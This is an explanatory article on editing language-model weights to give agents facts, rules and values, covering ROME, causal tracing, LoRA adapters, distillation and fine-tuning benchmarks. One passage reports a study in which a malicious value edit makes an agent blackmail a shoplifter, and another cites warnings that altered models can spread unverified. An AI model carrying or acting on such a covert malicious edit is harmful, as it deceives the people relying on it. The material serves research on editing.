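# Editing a Language Model's Weights to Give Agents Lasting Knowledge, Values and Rules

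## What it means to edit a language model's weights

A large language model is a program that continues text, and almost everything it can do depends on a very long list of numbers called its weights. Knowledge editing means deliberately changing some of those numbers after training so that the model holds a chosen fact, value or rule that it did not hold before. The usual reason for doing this is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. A model whose training data stops in early 2024 will keep naming Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico unless someone corrects it in each conversation, trains it again or changes its weights directly.

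The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of editing a model's weights to computer vision, where researchers treated a layer inside an image generator as a memory that they could rewrite. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early formal account of the task, which is to correct a network's mistakes on some inputs without changing its predictions on the others. Work on language models adopted both requirements.

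### How a model turns text into an answer

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. In training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, a program measures the error, and an optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, then run shorter rounds of training that turn the text-predictor into an assistant. A fact such as López Obrador's presidency of Mexico ends up in the weights because shifting them that way made texts that mention it easier to predict, not because anybody wrote "López Obrador" into a slot marked "president of Mexico".

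A language model's weights stop changing after training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as "trained once and frozen".

Take the prompt "The president of Mexico is". Each of its tokens passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and at every layer the model computes a vector for that token, its hidden state. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, usually in two steps:

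$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

(The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer can contribute to the answer only through these two additions.

Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each one before it. Where the query matches a key well, the corresponding value gets a large share in the sum that attention adds. This is how the vector for "is" comes to contain something about Mexico and something about presidents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time:

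$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sigma(hW_1)\,W_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that lets strong positive signals through and damps the rest.

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of the MLP as a memory. Each column of $W_1$ is a key, a pattern that the incoming vector may match, and the corresponding row of $W_2$ is the value that the layer adds when it does. If a key responds to "president of Mexico" and its value pushes the stream toward "López Obrador", replacing that value should change the answer. Many direct edits, which are small weight changes calculated for a particular target, are based on this interpretation.

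After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as a web search or a payment, carries them out, and returns the results as new text. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and take actions, which requires them to keep track of a task across steps and to reach information outside the training data. The model uses the same weights at every step, so an edit affects all of them. Errors are also more serious in an agent because it acts on them. A model that has learned the name of a former president as the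 current one would give a wrong answer in a chat, but an agent using that model to send official letters would write to the wrong person.

### What counts as an edit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Mexico, president, López Obrador). In the notation of Wang and colleagues, an edit swaps the object:

$$e = (s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$$

In the Mexican case $o^*$ is Claudia Sheinbaum. An edit may also insert a fact where the model had none, or erase one.

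People put questions to a model in sentences, and many different sentences ask for the same fact. The definition therefore needs a scope, $X_e$, which contains all the inputs that the edit ought to affect. If $f$ is the original model, $f^*$ the edited one and $y^*$ the new answer, then a perfect edit satisfies

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in X_e \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

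The lower line separates editing from ordinary retraining. Many procedures can make a model output "Sheinbaum", but it is hard to do so without changing any other answer. Wang and colleagues write that requirement as a strict constraint, with no allowance for small losses elsewhere.

Three tests follow from the definition. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) explains them using the Mexican presidency as an example, and the table adds detail to that example. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over test questions, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

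| Test | Example question | The edit passes if | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the president of Mexico? (the question behind the edit) | the answer is Sheinbaum | $\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{1}\{f^*(x_e)=y^*\}$ |
| Generality | Who currently leads Mexico? | the answer is still Sheinbaum | $\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_e}\mathbb{1}\{f^*(x)=y^*\}$ |
| Locality | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | the answer is the same as before the edit | $\mathbb{E}_{x\notin X_e}\mathbb{1}\{f^*(x)=f(x)\}$ |

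Locality compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the original model's, whether or not the original answers were correct. If the old model had the wrong British prime minister, a perfectly local edit keeps the mistake. No one can test every unrelated question, so testers pick a sample, and the score depends on what they pick. Wang and colleagues describe one team that deliberately chose unrelated questions close in meaning to the edit. For the Mexican case, that would mean asking about the president of Guatemala, which is a much better check than asking for the boiling point of water.

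An edit can also easily fail to achieve generality. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), powerful language models rewrote the weights of weaker ones, and the changes held across wordings only when the instructions specified which wordings would count towards the score. A good reliability score therefore proves little on its own. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) goes further, calling the success of model editing illusory and its foundation fragile.

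The formula in this definition is exact only once someone has decided which questions the edit should affect, and that decision is not mathematical. "Is the president of Mexico a woman?" does not reword the original question, but its answer should change with the edit. If the scope excludes it, the formula requires the old answer, which is now false. Researchers call such further changes ripple effects. Wang and colleagues score them separately as portability, giving the example of which party the current US president belongs to.

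### Facts, values and rules

Presidents fit neatly into triples. Much of what people want from an agent does not.

A knowledge edit targets a claim about the world. For example, an agent that drafts trade correspondence should address its letter to President Sheinbaum, and anyone can look up whether it got the name right.

An agent's values show in which action it chooses when several are available. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues extend the triple to values. The subject is either a moral scenario, with the agent's behaviour in it as the object, or an action, with a moral judgement of it as the object. In one of their examples, the agent is a security guard who sees somebody shoplifting. A benevolent edit makes it apprehend the shoplifter and contact the authorities, while a malicious edit of the same form makes it blackmail the shoplifter.

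A rule ties an action to a condition. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have to hold any payment above $500 until a person approves it. Such a rule isn't about a single subject, and it has to cover customers and sums that nobody listed in advance. *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats rules as a separate level of knowledge.

The scope gets harder to define as edits move away from facts. An edit about the Mexican presidency has a scope of roughly a set of rewordings plus some consequences, while the scope of an edit about honesty might include half of what an agent does. It is then not obvious which answers should stay the same for the edit to count as local.

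### What "permanent" can mean

The appeal of editing weights is that the change lasts, but people use "permanent" for three different properties.

Edits to a model's weights last across conversations almost by definition, since each new conversation runs on the same file. A fact in a prompt is gone once the task changes, as Fan and colleagues note, and MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* makes the same point about whatever a model picks up from examples in a chat.

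An edit may also hold up under challenge, such as when a user insists that López Obrador is still in office, or when the model reasons at length from older facts that all suggest he is. An edit that changes little more than the answer to one question could fail in these cases. Researchers use the term "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like one learned in ordinary training.

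Finally, an edit may survive later training. But developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, and nothing stops the optimiser from changing the weights that store the edit.

An edit that lasts across conversations may still lack the other two properties. Someone who has the weights can train them further or reverse the edit. Zhang and colleagues call direct weight changes "a more permanent solution" and argue that even a user with access to the weights cannot circumvent them, which is too strong as a general claim. It is fair as a contrast with corrections in an external memory, which such a user could leave out.

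### The comparison with gene editing

Franzen (2026) reported on an experiment at MIT under the headline *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and rewrite 0.016% of its weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi instead compares editing weights to reading and patching computer code.

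The patch is an odd showpiece for knowledge editing because it taught the model no mathematics. The original model tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and the patch cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. Takehi and colleagues describe the fault as reasoning loops, and *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites follow-up analyses that trace the gain to removing these loops. The biological comparison is still worth examining because it fits some parts of the process much better than others.

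CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, uses a guide molecule that matches a particular stretch of DNA, and for many genes biologists know which stretch to target. Researchers disagree about where facts are located in a language model. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites one group that placed them in a small set of neurons in the uppermost layers. Another group used causal tracing, which measures which hidden states an answer depends on, and placed them mostly in the MLPs of early layers. *But is it really in Rome?*, a check of the tracing method on the forum LessWrong, found the signal spread over several consecutive MLPs. Zhang and colleagues also found that methods for locating facts tend to pick out the region that deals with the entity (such as Mexico) and miss the rest of the fact. Some researchers doubt that MLP neurons "store" facts in any ordinary sense.

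An edit can still work despite this, because an answer depends on a long chain of additions and can be changed at many points along it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Human height is a closer biological parallel than the single gene. It depends on thousands of DNA variants, each with a small effect, so correcting one of them would barely change it.

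Making the change differs as well. DNA is a string of four letters, and an editor replaces, adds or removes letters. Weights are quantities, and an editor turns them up or down. Fan and colleagues, who had language models edit their own weights, supplied one such operation ready-made:

$$W \rightarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

This edit reduces the matrix $W$'s contribution to the hidden state along the direction $u$ by the fraction $\alpha$. It does so for every text, including text unrelated to the fault that prompted the edit.

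Rather different weights can evidently do much the same job in a model. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues took a copy of a model with 27 billion weights and overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix with noise, after which the copy solved almost nothing. The undamaged model then repaired the copy by writing its own numbers into those rows, without reading the original values. On image tasks that had played no part in the repair, the copy recovered to 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

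Those eight rows also show off-target effects in a network. A gene editor sometimes cuts DNA at a site that resembles the intended one. In a language model, an edit can change only the intended weights and still harm unrelated outputs, because the same matrix helps to process every token. Some side effects are beneficial. Astra's patch was meant for mathematics, but it also raised the small model's score on a test of instruction-following from 21.0% to 62.3%. The locality formula counts every changed answer outside the scope as a failure, even if the new answer is better.

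The comparison fits inheritance best, though models can be copied more exactly than organisms reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, considers weights as a kind of genome and points out that copying a weight file introduces no mutations. Every copy of an edited model therefore carries the edit. Descendants that people train further are less exact. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among the two million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them, and finds that models within a family strongly resemble each other, though some traits mutate. Bad edits can spread the same way. *Position* (2025), which argues that model editing poses serious safety risks, warns that people can upload and download altered models without any verification.

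Copying a model's weights file passes on only what is already in it. An edit does not reach copies that people downloaded before it was made, or a successor that the developer trains from scratch. A child model can also learn from text that its parent generates. Hintze tried this with a small pre-trained model, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

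## Choosing between a prompt, fine-tuning and an edit

Changing the weights is one way to get an agent to address its letters to President Sheinbaum, but it is rarely the first to try. The easiest way is to write "The president of Mexico is Claudia Sheinbaum" in the system prompt, the text that software places ahead of every conversation. Researchers call this in-context editing. The weights still encode López Obrador as president, but attention can carry the new name from the prompt to the position where the model has to produce it. Some versions add worked examples, including a few unrelated questions whose answers stay the same, to show the model which answers the new fact should change.

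Retrieval automates the choice of what goes into the prompt. Software stores documents outside the model, searches them when a question arrives and puts the best matches before the question in the prompt. Once a document is corrected, every later call that retrieves it gets the corrected version. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) criticises such systems for relying on long prompts and for retrieval errors. Agents that decide for themselves when to search may also fail to search when they should. For example, an agent writing a letter that names the president of Mexico may use the name its weights supply, even if it is out of date, without searching.

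Ordinary fine-tuning resumes training on new examples and may shift every weight in the model. A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the software adds to it:

$$\tilde{W} = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, in which $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, holds 65,536. The software can unload the adapter at any time or permanently add $BA$ to $W$. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less training data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality.

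A direct edit also changes few numbers, but those numbers are in the model's original weight matrices. Some editing methods leave these matrices unchanged and store each edit in an adapter or a memory, though *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) points out that such methods need extra components whenever the model runs.

| | System prompt | Retrieval | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA adapter | Direct edit |
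|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information sits | In text sent with each call | In documents outside the model | Across many or all weights | In a small added set of weights | In a few chosen matrices |
| How long it lasts | Until someone changes the prompt | Until someone changes the document | As long as the model file, though later training can weaken it | As long as the adapter stays loaded or merged | As long as the model file, though later training can weaken it |
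| Cost to install | Minutes of writing | Building and maintaining a search system | Training data and the most computing | Training data and less computing | Often seconds per fact, after some preparation |
| Cost per use | Every token, on every call | A search, plus the tokens it adds | No extra tokens | No extra tokens; a little computing unless merged | No extra tokens |
| Precision | Other conversations stay as they were; within one, the text can affect any answer | Depends on what the search finds | Low unless the training restrains it | Few weights change, but any answer may | Aimed at one fact; related answers may change too |
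| Who can override it | The operator, and sometimes a persuasive user | Anyone who can alter the documents or the prompt | Anyone who can retrain the model, and sometimes a prompt | Anyone who can unload it, and sometimes a prompt | Anyone who can change the weights, and sometimes a prompt |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Correct or delete the document | Restore the old file | Unload it, or subtract it if merged | Restore the old file, or subtract the change |
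| Access to weights | No | No | Yes, or a provider's tuning service | Yes, or a provider's tuning service | Yes |

People often want to change a model's weights because they expect the change to hold up when users contradict it, but the table only partly supports this. In-context editing works because a model will often follow its prompt even when the prompt conflicts with its weights. For the same reason, a user who types a false claim about the Mexican presidency into an edited model may override the edit.

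### What a million calls cost

Suppose an operator has a 2,000-token instruction and expects a million calls. Sending the instruction every time adds two billion input tokens. On 25 August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page, a third-party record of prices, listed GPT-5.5 at $5.00 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached input tokens. Cached input is text the provider has recently processed and stored. At the full price, the instruction costs $10,000. Because it is identical on every call, it is ideal for caching, and the bill falls to about $1,000 if nearly every call uses the cached copy.

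The computing for a weight change can be absurdly cheap by comparison. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, made 3,000 edits to a model with eight billion weights in about six minutes on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, using statistics that they had computed beforehand. If the processor rents for a dollar an hour (an assumption), that is ten cents. But nobody should budget ten cents. Someone has to write the training examples, check that the change works and check that it has broken nothing else. Call that $5,000. With $F$ for the one-off cost, $L$ for the length of the instruction and $p$ for the price per token, the weight change pays for itself after

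$$N = \frac{F}{L\,p}$$

calls, which is 500,000 at the full price and five million with caching. At a million calls the operator either saves $5,000 or loses $4,000, depending almost entirely on the cache. Rewriting the instruction every month would mean paying much of $F$ again each time.

This is only a rough guide, since customers cannot edit GPT-5.5 directly, and an operator who runs an open model pays for processors instead of tokens. Still, cost is no reason to edit a single fact, because the sentence about Sheinbaum is about ten tokens long, and including it in a million calls would add about $50 even without caching.

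The case for changing the weights is stronger when long prompts are sent at high volume. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed cut the tokens in its prompts by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Indeed went from under a million messages a month to roughly 20 million. Long documents in the prompt also take up memory while the model answers. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that a 128,000-token text took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory in the prompt, and under 50 megabytes once they had converted it into an adapter.

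### Turning a text into weights

That conversion belongs to a family of methods that start from a prompt and end with changed weights. One of them is prompt distillation, also called context distillation. According to *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers first used it to train a "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt into a model. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt $c$ and a question $x$. A second copy, the student, sees only the question, and training pulls its answers towards the teacher's by shrinking the average gap between them:

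$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x, c)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a set of practice questions, $T(x, c)$ and $S(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the possible answers, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the refund agent, $c$ might be a long policy document and $x$ a customer's complaint. After training, the student should handle the complaint as if the policy were in its prompt.

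The result depends heavily on the practice questions and on the sample answers to them, which the teacher normally writes. A student that trains on one question may learn little beyond it, so developers usually have a model write many. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student instead writes the answers without the prompt, and training moves them towards what the teacher would have written with it. The student therefore practises on its own mistakes. In both versions, the teacher's behaviour limits what the student can learn. If the model ignores part of a policy even when the policy is in its prompt, distillation won't teach the student to follow that part.

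Distillation is also slow. Charakorn and colleagues needed more than 100 seconds and 40 gigabytes of memory to distil one short passage from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They instead use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) had already done something similar with an earlier kind of adapter. Charakorn's group had also built Text-to-LoRA, which *PRISP* (2026) summarises as a hypernetwork that takes a task description and produces the matrices $A$ and $B$ for each target layer, with no further training for that task.

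Doc-to-LoRA does this for the contents of a document. The frozen language model processes the text, and the hypernetwork, which has 309 million trainable weights, takes the hidden states from each layer and produces a rank-8 adapter for the second matrix of every MLP. It splits a long document into chunks and stacks the resulting adapters. The hypernetwork is trained once, with the distillation objective, on a very large number of documents. A single pass through it then replaces a new round of distillation for each document.

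On SQuAD, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score the same model got with the passage in its prompt, and making the adapter took less than a second. On a 100-question subset, ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions per passage took over ten minutes and did worse, at 65.0% against the adapter's 86.6%. Text-to-LoRA was as quick as its successor but absorbed facts poorly, which Charakorn and colleagues attribute to its narrow training data.

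The paper suggests that the hypernetwork may have learned a biased kind of distillation that treats every later question as if it were about the document. This is worrying for knowledge editing, because an adapter made from a refund policy could then make the model mention refunds in a conversation about delivery times. Testing the model only on questions about the document would not detect this failure of locality.

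Development has nevertheless been quick. *vSFT* (2026) lists extensions to code repositories and agents' skills. It also uses such a network to update an agent's weights during a task when a supervisor corrects the agent in speech or writing.

SEAL, a method from MIT, keeps ordinary training but has the model write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications and is fine-tuned on that list with a LoRA adapter. The adapted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five such lists for each passage, and further training reinforces the list that improved the answers most.

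In their tests, the open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the SQuAD questions correctly without training on the passages, and training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any rounds of the outer loop raised accuracy to 39.7%, while adding implications from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training with the small model's own implications gave 47.0%.

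SEAL is slow, since testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it needs a ready-made set of questions and answers for every practice passage. The model's accuracy on earlier passages also fell gradually as Zweiger and colleagues updated it on one passage after another. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit far more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to try to improve itself, but in practice it covers only training data and settings, as SEAL does.

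### Was fine-tuning ever a bad editor?

Papers on direct editing have long used fine-tuning as a weak baseline for new methods to beat. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) disputed this, finding that fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on large sets of edits after two small changes, one of which was to train only on the tokens of the new answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, arguing that fine-tuning had looked weak because researchers ran it badly.

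Editing studies usually trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set several times in shuffled order. Yang and colleagues switched four existing fine-tuning methods from depth-first to breadth-first and changed nothing else. On Llama 3 8B, one method's reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. The other two barely changed, which the researchers attribute to flaws in those methods' design.

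They also split 1,000 edits into five groups and followed each group through training. By the time depth-first training had brought the fifth group to 96%, the first group had dropped to 51%. Breadth-first training left all five between 97% and 99%.

Their method, LocFT-BF, includes two further changes. The first was to average each training step over a batch of edits, which did much less damage to the model's general abilities than training on one edit at a time. The second was to choose which part of the model to train. They tried 160 places in Llama, and nearly all gave near-perfect reliability, which fits the doubts about whether a fact is stored in one location. For Llama, they chose a single MLP matrix in a late layer.

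With 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, LocFT-BF scored 99.0% on reliability and 75.8% on generality. AlphaEdit, a well-known direct editor, scored 64.5% and 40.6%, and took about 12 seconds per edit, while LocFT-BF took 0.27. Yang and colleagues then made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. Reliability was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%, while the average score on general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

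Their evaluation covers reliability, generality, general ability and speed, but not locality. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measured locality for LocFT-BF on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts. The edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, but locality was 1.87%, so almost none of the answers that should have stayed the same did. On ZsRE, locality was 51%. After the CounterFact edits, general ability fell from 62.1% to 41.9%, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss with the same model and similar tests. That gap is too wide to be noise, and it casts doubt on the claim that the editing is harmless.

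Ikram and colleagues found that LocFT-BF got 69.5% of its ZsRE edits right when the prompt set up a question-and-answer format, but only 25.2% when it didn't. They also saw its performance drop at 10,000 edits, which they attribute to the limited capacity of one layer. Yang and colleagues, however, had reported near-perfect reliability at 100,000 edits.

None of this restores the old ranking. In Jeong and colleagues' CounterFact test, AlphaEdit preserved only 15.8% of unrelated answers, and ROME, an earlier direct editor, preserved 1.0%. Both replies also propose fixes for fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues stop raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and penalise changes in the relative odds of all the other tokens. This raises locality from 1.87% to 44.75% but lowers generality from 55.8% to 47.4%. Ikram and colleagues remove from each training step the directions that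 would most disturb the model's performance on general text. Their method gets 80.5% of the edits right with the question-and-answer format and 57.4% without it.

Fine-tuning installs answers at least as well as direct editing does, but neither is yet precise with thousands of answers. Breadth-first training requires keeping all the old facts and training on them again whenever a new one is added, which Ikram and colleagues note may be impractical for very large or private collections. Many edits also change the model's output without making the fact available for reasoning, a problem that *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists as unsolved.

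### What customers of closed models can do

Someone who uses a model through a provider's API can't edit its weights directly because they don't have access to them. They can still use prompts and retrieval with any provider, but they can fine-tune only if the provider offers it. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. A company that trained its house rules into GPT-4.1 will lose them on that date, but it could reuse rules kept in a prompt with the next model.

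Other providers still offer tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can train Gemini models on their own examples, and Google Cloud lists adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS lists several Amazon Nova models for fine-tuning, along with Anthropic's old Claude 3 Haiku. In February 2026, AWS also extended Bedrock's reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model using feedback on its answers, to downloadable models such as Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A customer who wants a direct edit has to download an open model and run it.

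It is hard to establish whether any company sells a product that contains direct edits, because a company could edit its own model without announcing it. The Indeed case is ordinary fine-tuning. Yang, Jeong, Ikram and their colleagues all worked with downloadable models and benchmark questions. Yang and colleagues describe their results as "pushing the field closer to real-world deployment", which implies that direct edits had not reached real-world use in 2025.

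### A procedure for a fact, a house rule and a value

Whatever the target, a prompt is worth trying first because it takes minutes and can go out the same day. It also shows whether the wording produces the intended behaviour, and any later weight change has to do better than the prompt.

For a fact, the choice also depends on how soon it will change again. Prices, staff lists and stock levels belong in documents that the agent retrieves, and where a mistake would be serious, the software should force the search rather than let the model decide whether to search. The name of a president changes every few years and fits in one line, so it can go in the prompt. Editing the weights makes sense for a stable fact that the agent needs in tasks where nothing would trigger a search, provided the operator has access to the weights. A direct edit is enough for a handful of facts. For thousands, there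 is better evidence for localised fine-tuning in shuffled batches, with a constraint to limit changes to unrelated answers. With either method, the operator should test the edited model before letting it write any letters, for example by asking it who governs Guatemala.

A house rule, such as holding refunds above $500 for approval, should go in the system prompt. The payment software should also enforce the limit, so that the agent cannot send $501 without approval, whatever its weights or prompt contain. If the rule book grows to thousands of tokens and the number of calls passes the break-even point, distilling it into a LoRA adapter is the better choice. The practice cases should fall on both sides of each limit, so that the agent doesn't learn to hold every refund. A direct edit is a poor fit for such rules because the triple it changes has no obvious place for a condition.

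A value such as honesty has to hold in situations that nobody listed, so there is no single question to edit, although direct edits can change a model's answers to moral scenarios. Customers of closed models can write the value into the prompt and test it on difficult cases, or use a tuning service if their provider has one. An operator with the weights can train an adapter on many varied examples or documents, and should compare it with the prompt on situations that the training left out. The operator should merge the adapter only if it does better than the prompt, and should repeat the comparison after every later round of training, because further fine-tuning usually weakens earlier changes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found this for factual edits.

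## Changing a single fact

Most direct editing methods are based on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues designed it mainly to test a theory about how language models store facts, not as a practical way to train large models (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). ROME changes one matrix in one layer. To teach a model that Claudia Sheinbaum is president of Mexico, someone has to choose the layer, find the vector that represents Mexico there, work out what the layer should return for that vector, and adjust the matrix so that the layer returns it.

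### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by experiment. If GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it continues with "Seattle". The researchers ran each prompt of this kind three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally and the software saved every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the software added random noise to the vectors for the subject ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, so the model usually lost the answer.
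3. In the restored run, the software added the noise again but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the calculation continue.

If putting back a single state brings "Seattle" back, the answer depends on that state. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

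Across 1,000 facts that the model had right, the average probability of the correct word was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. States in the final layers at the last token of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. The new finding was a second group of influential states, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one state there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

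The team then restored only the MLPs' contributions at that token, which recovered 6.6 points, and only attention's, which recovered 1.6. In both cases they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing. Tracing therefore identified a range of layers rather than a single layer that held the fact.

The last subject token usually has the strongest effect, but there are exceptions. To predict where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the model relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in the newer models Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and again found the strongest effects at the last subject token.

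Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs receive a vector representing the subject and add vectors that encode its properties, and that attention in later layers then carries the property the prompt calls for to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### The layer as a store of keys and values

The earlier account of the MLP as a memory treated each neuron as a separate entry with its own key and value. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a visual tool for inspecting edits, contrast this per-neuron view with the per-layer view behind ROME. In the per-layer view, the whole vector that leaves the first matrix and passes through $\sigma$ is a single key $k$, and the second matrix turns it into a single value:

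$$v = Wk$$

(Here $W$ is the $W_2$ of the earlier formula, transposed so that it multiplies a column vector.) A matrix used like this is a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972. If the keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the matching values are the columns of $V$, a good memory is a $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. All the pairs are stored in the same entries of $W$, so changing one pair generally disturbs others.

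To get the key for Mexico, ROME runs the model on text that ends in "Mexico" and records the vector at the last subject token. That vector varies with the words before it, so ROME averages it over several short random openings that the model generates. Leaving out the openings lowered ROME's combined score from 89.2 to 86.1.

Getting the value takes a small optimisation, during which no weight changes. The software replaces the MLP's output at "Mexico" with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ for up to 20 steps to make this sum small:

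$$-\log P_z(\text{Sheinbaum} \mid \text{"The president of Mexico is"}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{"Mexico is a"}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{"Mexico is a"})\big)$$

The first term, which ROME also averages over the random openings, makes the new answer likely. The second term keeps the model treating Mexico as a country. Without such a restraint, an edit can cause what Meng and colleagues call essence drift. When they used a constrained form of fine-tuning to make a model place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model began describing the island as a university campus. The resulting vector $v$ must encode everything useful that the layer contributes about Mexico, including the new president.

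### The smallest change that installs the fact

The remaining task is to find a new matrix $W'$ with $W'k = v$. Infinitely many matrices satisfy that equation, and ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for the stored keys least.

Write $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change. The output for a stored key $k_i$ then moves by $\Delta k_i$, and the total squared movement over all stored keys is $\|\Delta K\|^2$. The problem is

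$$\min_{\Delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k = v - Wk.$$

Meng and colleagues phrase it as keeping $W'K$ as close as possible to $V$. This comes to the same thing, given their assumption that $W$ is already the best fit to the stored pairs. A constraint of this kind calls for a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $u$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta K\|^2 - u^{\top}\big(\Delta k - (v - Wk)\big)$$

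Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta KK^{\top} = uk^{\top}$. With $C = KK^{\top}$, which is symmetric, this becomes

$$\Delta = u\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ and using the constraint gives $u$, and with it the whole edit:

$$W' = W + u\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad u = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

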